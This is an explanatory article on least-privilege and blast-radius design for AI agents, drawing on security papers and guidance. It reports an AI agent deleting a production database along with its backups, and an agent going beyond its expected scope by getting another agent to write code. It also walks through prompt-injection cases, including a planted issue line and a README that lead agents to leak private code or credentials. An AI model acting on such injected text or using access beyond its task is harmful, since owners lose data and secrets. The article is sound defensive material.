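# Least-privilege design for AI agents and the residual trust that remains

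## What least privilege means for an AI agent

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or person should have only the access their task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. They wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job."

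Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error." Deliberate misuse was a secondary concern. If fewer privileged programs interact, there are fewer opportunities for someone to abuse a privilege, and fewer programs to audit when someone does. In one of their examples of divided authority, an airline reservation clerk needs to book and cancel seats, while a boarding clerk also needs the passenger list for certain flights. The airline may keep that list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. This restriction makes sense even if the airline trusts the clerk. Saltzer and Schroeder also offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely.

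Least privilege is now standard advice for AI agents too. An agent is a language model that has tools and credentials and chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to limit each agent's tools on this principle. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends the same and says agents should not run with administrator privileges. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, tells developers to check an agent's access to a tool before each call. Google goes further and recommends permissions that follow the agent's current task and its user's intent, whereas a traditional program might get its permissions only once. None of this guidance is legally binding yet.

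### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. Everything else it does goes through a harness, the software that links the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the scaffold through which a model receives context, proposes actions, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself. Tools are the functions that the harness offers, such as reading a file, running a command or calling a web service. Many tools need a credential, meaning a password, key, token or session that lets its holder act under an identity. The credential gives access to resources such as files, servers and accounts.

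Suppose a developer has 50 repositories on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code. Each repository holds one project's files, their history, and its "issues", which are bug reports and requests. The developer asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues in one repository, and later to fix that repository's failing build, the automatic process that compiles and tests the code.

For the summary, the harness sends the model the developer's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a request to list the repository's issues. The harness runs the tool, which attaches the developer's GitHub token. GitHub checks the token and returns the issues. The harness adds them to the model's context (the text the model works from), and the model either requests another tool call or writes its answer. *Systems Security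 Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop of repeated tool calls on a user's behalf. GitHub checks only whether the token is valid for the request, so the result is the same whether the developer, a mistake by the model or a stranger's text prompted the call.

A good model is therefore not enough. *Trustworthy agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, names four layers that determine how an agent behaves: model, harness, tools and environment. An attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) makes a similar point by writing an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the tools, E the execution environment and P the privileges. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum for the task and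 the excess spreads through calls to T. The notation is informal, but it separates privilege from ability, so swapping in a better M does not reduce P.

For the developer's summary, P should contain permission to read the issues of one repository. The summary needs no write access and probably doesn't need the code. For the build fix, P should contain permission to read the code and the build's logs, run the tests, and write to a branch, a separate line of changes that can be reviewed before it joins the main code. At the start, neither task appears to need the other 49 repositories. A token with write access to all 50 would work for both tasks and save the developer some setup, but a single mistake could then affect any of them. This would enlarge the agent's blast radius, the harm still possible with enforced controls in place. A scoped token, which works only for named repositories and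 operations, would reduce it.

### Permission and effective authority

A list of permissions usually understates what a program can do. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do directly to an object such as a file, while its authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. Suppose Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob still has no permission to read the file, but he has the authority to read it, and neither has broken a rule of the system. An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through tools, credentials and other programs.

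In the failing build example, the agent can cause effects far beyond its own permissions. Suppose the developer lets the agent write to a branch of one repository and do nothing else. Many build systems run automatically on new code, and some hold secrets, such as the keys for deploying software. If the agent can edit a script that the build runs, it can make the build do things that the agent has no permission to do itself. Goel calls such pipelines privilege amplifiers. The agent may sit in a sandbox (an execution environment that restricts the files, processes and network it can reach) while the workflows it triggers run outside the sandbox with production credentials and deployment rights.

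Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever get access to file X, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. Working out authority is even harder, because it also depends on how all the programs involved behave. Miller and Shapiro note that a conservative analysis can return a reliable "no", but otherwise it can only return "maybe".

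They also thought it unclear whether least privilege should mean least permission or least authority, and considered the difference enormous. They illustrated it with two Unix commands that both copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names and has to open the files itself. Because the user could have named any file, the program's *least* authority is everything the user can reach. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open, so the program needs no other access. (On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with the user's full authority, but doesn't need it.) The minimum authority therefore depends on how the program receives the request, even when the result is the same. An agent that receives the developer's whole GitHub account plus the name of a repository is like `cp`,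 while one that receives a connection to a single repository is much closer to `cat`.

For agents, least privilege seems better read as least authority, because the harm comes from the effects of what the agent does. It makes little difference to the developer whether the agent deleted something itself or got a build script to do it.

### Confused deputies, ambient authority and prompt injection

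Someone with no access to the developer's repositories can still get the agent to misuse its own access. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* illustrates this pattern with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so engineers had given it a licence to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

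The user did not need access to that file, because the compiler had access. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it on someone else's behalf. Hardy explained why simple patches would not work. The compiler could refuse to write to its own directory, but some users had good reason to put output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having two sources of authority, the licence and the user's own rights, and no way to specify which one a given write should rely on.

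Systems that work this way rely on ambient authority, which a program inherits from its surroundings. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program's request to open a file succeeds or fails without the program choosing a credential to present. Agents often inherit a good deal of authority like this. Goel lists keys in environment variables (settings that programs on a machine can read), network access to internal services, and the right to run commands. A coding agent started from a developer's ordinary terminal may be able to use whatever the developer has logged into there, even if no one meant to grant that access.

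Attackers usually trick an agent through prompt injection. They hide instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if its owner had given them. If the developer's repository is public, a stranger can typically file an issue on it. This might be an ordinary-looking bug report with one extra line telling any AI agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. The model then has the developer's request and the stranger's line in the same context, both as plain text. If it acts on the stranger's line and the token covers all 50 repositories, GitHub will accept every step. Goel describes a variant in which a project's introductory README file recommends certain commands as part of code analysis. The agent runs them, the commands pick up credentials from the environment, and an outbound request sends those credentials to the attacker, all without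 a software bug.

Goel also tested this on a simple agent built around OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools. Without defences, the agent strayed beyond its task in nine of ten runs when repository files contained planted instructions, and in all ten runs when secrets were stored in environment variables. The tests were small, used a model that has since been superseded, and were designed to bring the problem out, so they don't show how often it happens in real use, but they do suggest that the attack doesn't take much skill.

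Christodorescu and colleagues explain why it is hard to make a model ignore every instruction that doesn't come from its owner. An agent asked to summarise an issue may find that it depends on a second issue and decide to summarise both, as a helpful assistant should. Tool documentation is also outside text that changes the agent's behaviour, and the agent needs it to learn to use the tool. They distinguish useful guidance from an attack by where the text came from and how much it changes the agent's behaviour. Web browsers face a similar problem with untrusted scripts, and handle it by tracking each script's source and restricting what it can access. Agents have much weaker versions of both protections. Training a model to refuse unauthorised requests helps, but a guard that stops 99% of them still leaves 1% for an attacker to find. Limits enforced outside the model hold even when an injection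 works.

### Why agents fit the principle badly

Least privilege assumes that someone can specify a job and the access it needs. This is roughly true for an ordinary phone app. The developer picks permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to check that the app uses them for its stated purpose. An analyst can't check an agent this way because it has no fixed program to read.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change. The agent could start again with an empty context, which is secure but discards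 what it has learned. Or it could keep the context, but then something has to work out the new permissions with possibly hostile text in that context.

The developer's agent has the same difficulty when it moves from the issue summary to the build, because it goes from reading to writing. Its needs may change again halfway through the fix if the build is failing because of a shared library in another of the 50 repositories. Neither the developer nor the agent would have known this at the start, because finding it out was part of the job. A grant that covers one repository would then block the work, but a grant that covers everything the agent might need would give most runs far more access than they use. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, poses the open question of how to establish least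 privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Permissions can also create risks in combination. An agent that can read a private repository and post public comments can leak the private code. Either permission alone does little harm, because a leak requires both access to private data and a way to send it out. Goel treats this as a separate category of risk, since no single tool call is unsafe and a check that examines calls one at a time will pass them all. Least privilege in its simplest form can miss this risk, because a developer could justify every permission on the agent's list even though the list as a whole is dangerous.

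In a post drawing on public comments on its concept paper, NIST says that many of the challenges with AI agents are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". That seems fair for an old mistake with a known remedy, such as issuing a token that covers 50 repositories when the task needs one, but less fair for a program that works out its next step as it goes, partly from text that strangers can write.

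### Owners, operators and residual trust

The party that sets an agent's limits may not be the one whose property is at stake. The owner is the person or organisation whose accounts and resources the agent acts on, and who authorises its work. The operator runs the agent's host, holds its keys and sets its policy. A developer who runs the coding agent on a personal laptop is both. If the developer uses a hosted coding service, the company behind it is the operator, because its servers run the harness and store the token. The developer can still choose a narrow token, but then has to trust the company with it.

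The tightest limits that still allow the build fix are a token that reaches one repository and expires when the task ends, and a sandbox that closes off the rest of the machine. Even then, the developer's residual trust leaves three risks. The agent can write unsafe code into the repository it has permission to change. A thief who steals the developer's credentials can act as the developer, whose access the agent's limits don't restrict. A single operator who controls the host, the keys and the policy can misuse the agent's access or loosen its limits without anyone else's agreement.

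## How to work out an agent's blast radius

Blast-radius analysis determines how much harm an agent could do if it made a mistake or was hijacked. It assumes the failure has happened, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often the model will go wrong or follow an injected instruction.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, separates three quantities. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take, and where it can send things. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

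OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad, because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If an employee has to approve each message, the agent can't leak data that way on its own. But the agent has already read the records by then, and approving messages doesn't block other ways for data to get out, so the company has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

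Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines blast radius as what one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision, which is close to OpenAI's maximum completed effect. Only enforced controls reduce the blast radius. Jarmak points out that a warning in the prompt leaves it unchanged, because the agent still holds the same credentials after reading the warning.

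The questions that OpenAI recommends asking about a deployment come down to roughly four steps:

1. List the agent's credentials, its tools and the destinations it can send data to.
2. Follow each of these to everything it can reach, including through other programs and agents.
3. Mark the effects that nobody could undo, or could undo only at great cost.
4. Find the next independent decision on each path, and write down the worst thing the agent could finish before it.

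OpenAI also asks which untrusted inputs can influence the agent, and which outcomes would be hard to notice afterwards. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes a quicker version, in which Anthropic's security team multiplies scope by severity. Scope might range from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an annoyance to a serious incident. This is probably enough to sort many proposals, but too coarse to choose between two ways of setting up the same agent.

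### Listing what the agent can reach

The developer with 50 repositories wants a summary of one repository's open issues. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) works through nearly the same case, with a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through the GitHub MCP server. This program offers GitHub's functions as tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. If the developer signs in with an older type of token, which covers all 50 repositories, the agent can use about 40 tools in each one, including 16 that can write. The summary needs two read-only tools in one repository.

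If every tool works in all 50 repositories, the agent has 40 × 50 = 2,000 tool-repository combinations, and 16 × 50 = 800 of them are writes. The task needs 2 of the 2,000 combinations, or one in a thousand.

The number of possible tool combinations depends heavily on the software. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counts over 90 tools in the official GitHub server, which would make more than 4,500 combinations. Most programs that connect to such servers also pick up new tools automatically, so the list can grow without the developer doing anything. The token is a better place to start than the tool list, because GitHub checks the token regardless of how many tools the server offers. An agent that can read the token and run commands can also call GitHub without using the listed tools.

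Even an accurate count is a poor measure of harm. Suppose 49 of the repositories hold old experiments, and one holds a live website that updates itself whenever the main code changes. Taking away write access to those 49 removes 784 of the 800 write combinations, or 98% of them. The worst outcome stays the same, because the agent can still put bad code on the website.

Weighting the permissions by type helps a little. *Granite* (2025) ranks the permissions available to GitHub's automated workflows. It rates write access to a repository's contents as critical, because it allows someone to insert a backdoor, and write access to test results as medium. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. With those weights, the developer's broad token scores 3,600 (1,200 for reads and 2,400 for writes), but a write to the website still counts the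 same as a write to an abandoned experiment.

Giving read access a low weight can also mislead. *Granite* rates read access to contents as low risk, which seems wrong for a developer whose private repositories hold valuable code or passwords someone forgot to remove. Parkinson and colleagues deliberately leave confidentiality out of their weights and handle it with a separate label for sensitive data.

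Read access to a database can do other kinds of damage. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that answer questions by querying company databases. Several legitimate queries can together reveal something that none would reveal alone. An attacker who plants a few skewed values in a shared table can also make an ordinary query use orders of magnitude more computing resources, which may shut out other users. Wang and colleagues ran 14 attack techniques against six systems, including two commercial cloud services, and found substantial weaknesses. They measured blast radius separately from the attack success rate. The two need not rise together, since an attack that rarely works may still expose everything.

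It is easy to overlook what an agent can do through other agents. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that helps the company respond to technical incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents. The worst outcome his team could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. In November 2025 the team moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived yet, and used Slack to ask another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

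Clinton calls this an expanded blast radius, but the permissions did not change. If the coding agent was already answering requests in Slack, the first agent's effective authority had always included a way to get code written, and the analysis missed it because the older model never tried. Clinton advises setting limits on access and actions rather than relying on beliefs about what the current model can do. For the developer, this means tracing a permission to post messages to every person or system that might act on them.

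### Effects that nobody can undo

*Reversible* can mean several things. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes, which fit the developer's agent roughly as follows:

- Some actions change nothing, such as reading an issue.
- Some have an exact inverse. The agent can add a label to an issue and then remove it.
- Some have no inverse, but someone can compensate for them at a cost. The developer can replace a faulty version of the website, though visitors have already seen it.
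- Some have no remedy, such as publishing private code that strangers then copy.

Once an agent has taken an action from the last two classes, it can't avoid the loss, however capable it is. The loss has to be prevented beforehand, either by building tools whose actions are reversible by default or by delaying the irreversible step.

Actions that change nothing need some care. Reading a private file leaves nothing to reverse, but it puts the text in the model's context, and as OpenAI notes, disclosure can be permanent.

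The effort needed to undo an action also matters, because people can reverse many actions given a week. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) therefore defines reversibility relative to a budget, k. An action is reversible within k if some plan can undo its possible outcomes at a cost of no more than k. The strictest version uses the worst-case cost, not the average. An agent could go ahead with an action when its recovery cost is guaranteed to be small, and ask a human about the rest. If the developer sets k at 30 minutes of work, deleting a branch is probably fine when the developer's laptop has a copy, and needs approval when it doesn't.

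The last step is to find the next decision that is made independently of the agent. OpenAI describes a coding agent that has to fix a bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run tests and open a draft pull request (a proposed change for someone to review), but it can't merge the change. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency and turn off a security test. If the agent follows them and every other control fails, the result is still only a harmful proposal, because somebody else decides whether to merge it.

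That holds only if the decision is independent. An agent that can approve its own pull request, or change the rule that requires approval, is not subject to an independent check. A human reviewer may not be much better after many requests in a day. Jarmak warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains people to approve by reflex, and recommends asking for approval of whole operations, such as one deployment plan, instead of every small command.

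For the developer, three ways of setting up the agent compare like this:

| | Token for all 50 repositories | Token for reading one repository's issues | Token for one repository's build fix, with review before merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Everything the token allows in 50 repositories | The issues of one repository | The code and build logs of one repository, and a branch to write to |
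| Effective blast radius | Leaked, damaged or lost code in any repository, and harm to anything those repositories deploy | A misleading summary, and leaked issues if the repository is private | Bad code on the branch, leaked code, and harm through any build that the branch sets off |
| Maximum completed effect | Private code made public, or bad code on the live website | A misleading summary in front of the developer | Whatever an automatic build can do before the review |

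If the build runs before the pre-merge review, the review offers less protection than it seems to, because it can't prevent anything the build has already done. The developer would have to check what the build can reach before relying on the reviewer.

### Scoring resources against a budget

The comparison above relies on judgement. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tries to make part of it exact, for systems in which a person gives a task to an agent and the agent hands parts of it to sub-agents. Muruaga calls each of these a principal and numbers them along the chain, from the person, p₀, to the last sub-agent. Every resource r has a score between 0 and 1, written blast(r), for how much harm could come through it. Every principal has a ceiling on the total it may spend, β_max, and a running total of what it has spent so far, β_consumed. Its maximal blast radius is then

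`BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ) }`

R(S(pᵢ)) is the set of resources that the principal has permission to use. The part in braces is the set of resources whose score fits within the remaining budget. A resource must be in both sets for the principal to reach it.

Suppose the developer's agent has permission to use three repositories. The documentation scores 0.1, a shared library scores 0.4 and the live website scores 0.8. The agent's ceiling is 0.5, so at the start it can reach the documentation and the library, but not the website. It then works on the library, which uses up 0.4 and leaves 0.1. The documentation is now the only repository it can reach, even though its permissions haven't changed.

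Muruaga proves that this set never grows as work passes down the chain:

`BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁)`

A sub-agent can't reach anything its parent couldn't. It gets only the permissions that its parent and its own role have in common, so it can't gain new ones. Its ceiling can't be higher than its parent's, and it inherits the amount its parent has already spent, so its remaining budget can't be larger either.

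A sub-agent must inherit its parent's spending, because otherwise a hijacked agent could refill its budget at any time by delegating to a new sub-agent. If the developer's agent has spent 0.4 of its 0.5 ceiling, a sub-agent it creates has at most 0.1 left. If the sub-agent started from zero instead, it could spend the full 0.5 and reach the library again.

The theorem guarantees only that the blast radius doesn't grow along a single chain of agents. The radius may stay the same, as when an agent passes on everything it has. The guarantee also doesn't cover the combined use of agents working in parallel. Two sub-agents, each with a limit of 0.5, could use 0.4 apiece and together exceed the original ceiling unless the system keeps one running total for both.

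Most of the difficulty is in choosing the scores, which whoever sets up the system must do in advance. Muruaga suggests deriving them from records that large organisations already keep, such as asset classifications and studies of what an outage would cost. A developer working alone has no such records and would have to guess. If the developer scored the website at 0.3 instead of 0.8, the theorem would still hold, but the agent could change the website with 0.2 to spare.

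The theorem assumes that the scores are the same for every principal, that permissions only narrow, and that the running total is correct. Its guarantee also requires an uncompromised gateway outside the model that checks every action. Muruaga tested an implementation on 99 chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. This is good evidence that the code follows the rules, but it can't show that anyone's scores are right.

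A single permitted action can also do damage. Muruaga's full system has other checks, including a list of actions that an agent may not combine. On the public test set InjecAgent, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm. These attacks each used one permitted action, and stopping them would require checking the action's details, such as who receives a payment.

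### What software can work out in advance

No program can read the permissions of every possible system and correctly report everything an agent could ever reach. Saltzer and Schroeder had asked whether O'Hara might gain access to a file by first changing who controls it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman turned this question into a mathematical problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They modelled a computer system as a table of who holds which rights over what, together with commands that change the table when certain rights are present. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether someone could eventually gain a right they shouldn't have.

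The proof builds a protection system whose commands imitate an arbitrary computer program. A particular right leaks only if that program eventually stops. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The result covers all possible protection systems, and a simpler system can be much easier to analyse. In the take-grant model, people, programs and files are points in a graph, and arrows between them carry rights. A program with a "take" right over another point can copy any right that point holds. A program with a "grant" right over another point can give that point any of its own rights. The only other operations are creating new points and removing rights. Lipton and Snyder showed in 1977 that, under these limited rules, a computer can decide whether someone could obtain a given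 right, and that the time needed to decide is proportional to the size of the graph.

If the developer's agent has a "take" right over the build system, and the build system can write to the website, the analysis will show that the agent can get write access to the website. Real permissions on GitHub or a cloud service don't follow the take and grant rules exactly, so the developer would have to simplify them first. A cautious simplification adds arrows wherever there is doubt. As in Miller and Shapiro's account, the analysis can then reliably rule out access, but can otherwise show only that the agent might be able to get it.

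In *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about agents themselves. They suppose that a checker could correctly decide whether any given agent will ever break its permissions. They then construct an agent instructed to run some program internally and delete the root directory only if the program stops. The checker would have to decide whether the program stops, which no method can do for every program, so no such checker can exist. They conclude that fixed permissions can't govern agents.

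That conclusion seems too strong. The proof shows that nobody can always predict whether an agent will *try* to delete the directory, but the developer doesn't need that prediction if the operating system blocks the deletion. Blast-radius analysis doesn't need such predictions either, because it covers everything the surrounding system would allow, however unlikely the model is to do it. The result may be far more pessimistic than anything that happens in practice. An agent with permission to read email may use it to summarise meetings or to find password-reset links, as Shi and colleagues point out, and the analysis has to include both.

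Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, applies this kind of cautious analysis to groups of agents. Parisel argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses two things. The first is gatekeeping, where an agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. The second is composition, where an agent's reach depends on what other agents will do under its influence. Parisel proposes supplementing least privilege with least autonomy, which limits the authority that arises when the permissions of several agents combine.

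The method arranges an organisation's resources in a tree, with departments as branches and individual resources as leaves. The distance between two actions depends on how far apart their resources are:

`d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)`

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with sensitivity. Two resources that share only the root have D = 0, so their distance is F/2, and two that share a branch one level down have a distance of F/8. Parisel also calls this distance a blast radius, though it measures how widely an agent's authority spreads, not how much harm the agent can do. The distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero, a limitation Parisel acknowledges.

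The analysis then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the distances between their actions reach a threshold that the organisation has chosen, and the first agent can either write something the second reads or exchange messages with it. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. Ten agents with 100 actions each need at most 10 × 9 × 100² = 900,000 comparisons, which a modern computer can do quickly.

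Suppose the developer adds a second agent that reviews pull requests and can approve them. The reviewing agent reads text that the coding agent writes, so an attacker who hijacks the coding agent may be able to use that text to get bad code approved. The attacker would then control a decision that looked independent. Parisel calls this pattern decision manipulation.

The threshold determines whether the analysis catches this. If the reviewing agent can also read the cloud account that runs the website, the two agents' permissions are probably far enough apart to produce an arrow. If both agents work only in one repository, the distance between all their actions is zero, so the analysis misses the link at any threshold above zero. Parisel leaves such local cases to ordinary access controls, so the developer would still have to look for them by hand.

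### Backups within the agent's reach

In spring 2026 a software practitioner reported that an agent had deleted a live production database in nine seconds. Nobody could recover the backups. Jarmak traces the loss to a single cause, which is that the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, April 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor.

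The account comes from the person affected, and as Jarmak notes, it can't show how often such incidents happen. It also doesn't establish what led the agent to delete the database. Neither gap matters much for the blast radius, because once the agent had the credential, it needed no extra access or skill to delete the backups. The operator thought of the database and its backups as separate, but the permission system gave the same identity access to both.

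Counting permissions would have helped little here, because permission to delete the data and permission to delete the backups were together enough to cause a permanent loss. An analyst who had marked the data deletion as reversible because backups existed would have been wrong, since the agent could delete the backups too.

The means of recovery therefore have to be outside the agent's control. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to the agent should allow it to delete, rewrite or replace backups, or shorten how long the system keeps them. If the agent needs to know when the last backup ran, it can check a read-only status page. A separate administrator account should control the backups, and the agent shouldn't be able to gain access to that account through its normal process for requesting more access.

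An agent's blast radius also includes what it can do indirectly. An agent that can't delete a backup might be able to take on an administrator's role, edit the policy that protects the backup, find a stored administrator token, or ask a less restricted program to do the deletion. Jarmak suggests testing the boundary in two ways. First, the agent's ordinary identity should try the forbidden action, and the system should refuse. Second, an identity with temporary extra access should succeed at the one action it is meant to perform and fail at related destructive actions. These tests cover only the current configuration, so someone has to repeat them whenever a role, permission or tool changes.

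If the agent's token covers the developer's whole GitHub account, a second copy of all 50 repositories in that account is a poor backup. A copy in another account, under a credential that the agent's machine never holds, is much better. It should keep old versions too, because a copy that automatically syncs every change will also delete whatever the agent deletes. Backups only help with lost or damaged data. If the agent publishes private code, a backup can't make it private again.

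### A budget for irreversible losses

Narrow permissions for each agent don't limit what many agents do together. Suppose the developer runs 50 agents, one for each repository, and each has a token for its own repository only. If an update to a popular library is compromised and every agent installs it, all 50 repositories will contain the bad code, even though no agent exceeded its permissions.

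*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a shared account to deal with this. Each action that affects the outside world has a charge equal to the loss likely to remain after every attempt to recover. The charge is close to zero for a cancelled draft order and large for a signed long-term contract. Because the loss is uncertain, the charge uses a pessimistic estimate, such as the amount the real loss would stay below 95% of the time.

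Before an action goes ahead, a trusted program outside the model looks up the action's charge and checks the balances of the agent, its workflow, and the organisation that owns them. If the charge would push any of these over its limit, the program refuses the action or passes it to a human. Otherwise it reserves the amount in all three balances at once, so that two agents can't use the same remaining balance. The agent never sets its own charges, and the program gives an unfamiliar type of action the highest charge that might apply.

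Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to have $250,000 at risk in total. An alert about rising prices then gave every agent a reason to buy at the same time. When only the individual agents had limits, every purchase was within the rules, but the company exceeded its own limit in all 300 runs. The amount at risk averaged 2.4 times that limit, and with 1,000 agents it was 48 times the limit.

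With the shared budget, no run exceeded the limit. The charge was 52% of each order's value, so a $50,000 order used $26,000 of the budget, and at most nine such orders would fit within $250,000. The budget also stopped useful work. It allowed only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and afterwards even routine orders had to wait for it to refill.

The budget depends on accurate charges, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler name as the main unsolved problem. When the charges were half what they should have been, 32% of runs went over the limit, with no sign of trouble in the accounts. Charges that are too high are easier to notice, because the agents stop getting work done. The assumption that losses are independent can also fail. When the event that set off the rush also made the orders harder to cancel, so that the company recovered 25% of their value instead of 75%, 59% of runs went over the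 limit.

Agents seem to fail together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined records from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, in which agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered a given instruction took the same kind of outside action. These are test environments, but the result makes sense because the agents share both the text and the tendency to follow it.

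The developer will find it harder to put a number on the harm from a leaked repository. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow separate budgets for money, lost data and downtime where no common unit exists, but somebody still has to choose the numbers. Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget for how much extra access an agent holds and for how long. They point out that a leak can take seconds, so an agent could do all its damage while well within budget. For access whose misuse nobody could undo, they recommend either forbidding it or requiring approval each time the agent uses it.

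## Limiting permissions to the task

A developer who can't estimate the harm from a leaked repository can still avoid giving the agent access to it. For the issue summary, the developer would allow two tools, on one repository, until the summary is done. Limiting the tools isn't enough by itself, because the same tool can be harmless with some inputs and dangerous with others.

### From a request to a tool call

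Suppose the developer asks for a summary of the open issues in the documentation repository, and the model generates a call to the `list_issues` tool. The call's arguments, the inputs that determine what the tool acts on, are the repository's name and the word "open".

Before the tool runs, a program outside the model checks the call against a policy, a set of rules about what the agent may do. If the policy allows the call, the tool runs, and GitHub still checks the token itself. If the policy forbids the call, the model gets an error message and can try something else or ask the developer.

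*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for deciding separately whether to allow each action, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start and trusting everything it does with it.

Someone can narrow the developer's request at five levels:

1. Visible tools: the harness can describe the two tools for reading issues and leave out the other 38 or so.
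2. Invocation: the model may see a tool but be able to call it only under certain conditions, such as after the developer's approval.
3. Arguments: the agent may call `list_issues`, but only for the documentation repository.
4. Returned data: the tool can leave out private fields, or mark the text as coming from strangers so that later checks can take this into account.
5. Delegation: if the agent gives part of the work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can receive permission to read issues and nothing else.

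Many systems limit which tools an agent has but not how it uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits several common agent frameworks and finds that they work this way by default, without checking individual calls. An agent with a tool for posting comments could then comment anywhere its access token allows.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a harness for coding agents that predicts what a task will need and sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task. It sets this limit before the agent reads any repository text or tool output, so instructions planted there by a stranger can't influence it. When the agent later creates a sub-agent, it has to state the sub-agent's role, its subtask and the permissions it wants, all of which must fit within the limit. However, the prediction may be wrong, for example if the failing build turns out to depend on another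 repository.

### Why the check has to be outside the model

The easiest policy to implement is a sentence in the prompt telling the agent which tools to use. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists relying on the agent's judgement without an independent check as a common mistake.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how often such instructions fail, using 507 tools and 200 tasks, each designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Uppala ran each task in three ways: the model saw every tool without guidance, saw every tool along with a list of the permitted ones, or worked through a proxy, a program that hides forbidden tools from the model and also checks each call. The table gives the share of tasks in which the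 model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | List of permitted tools in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

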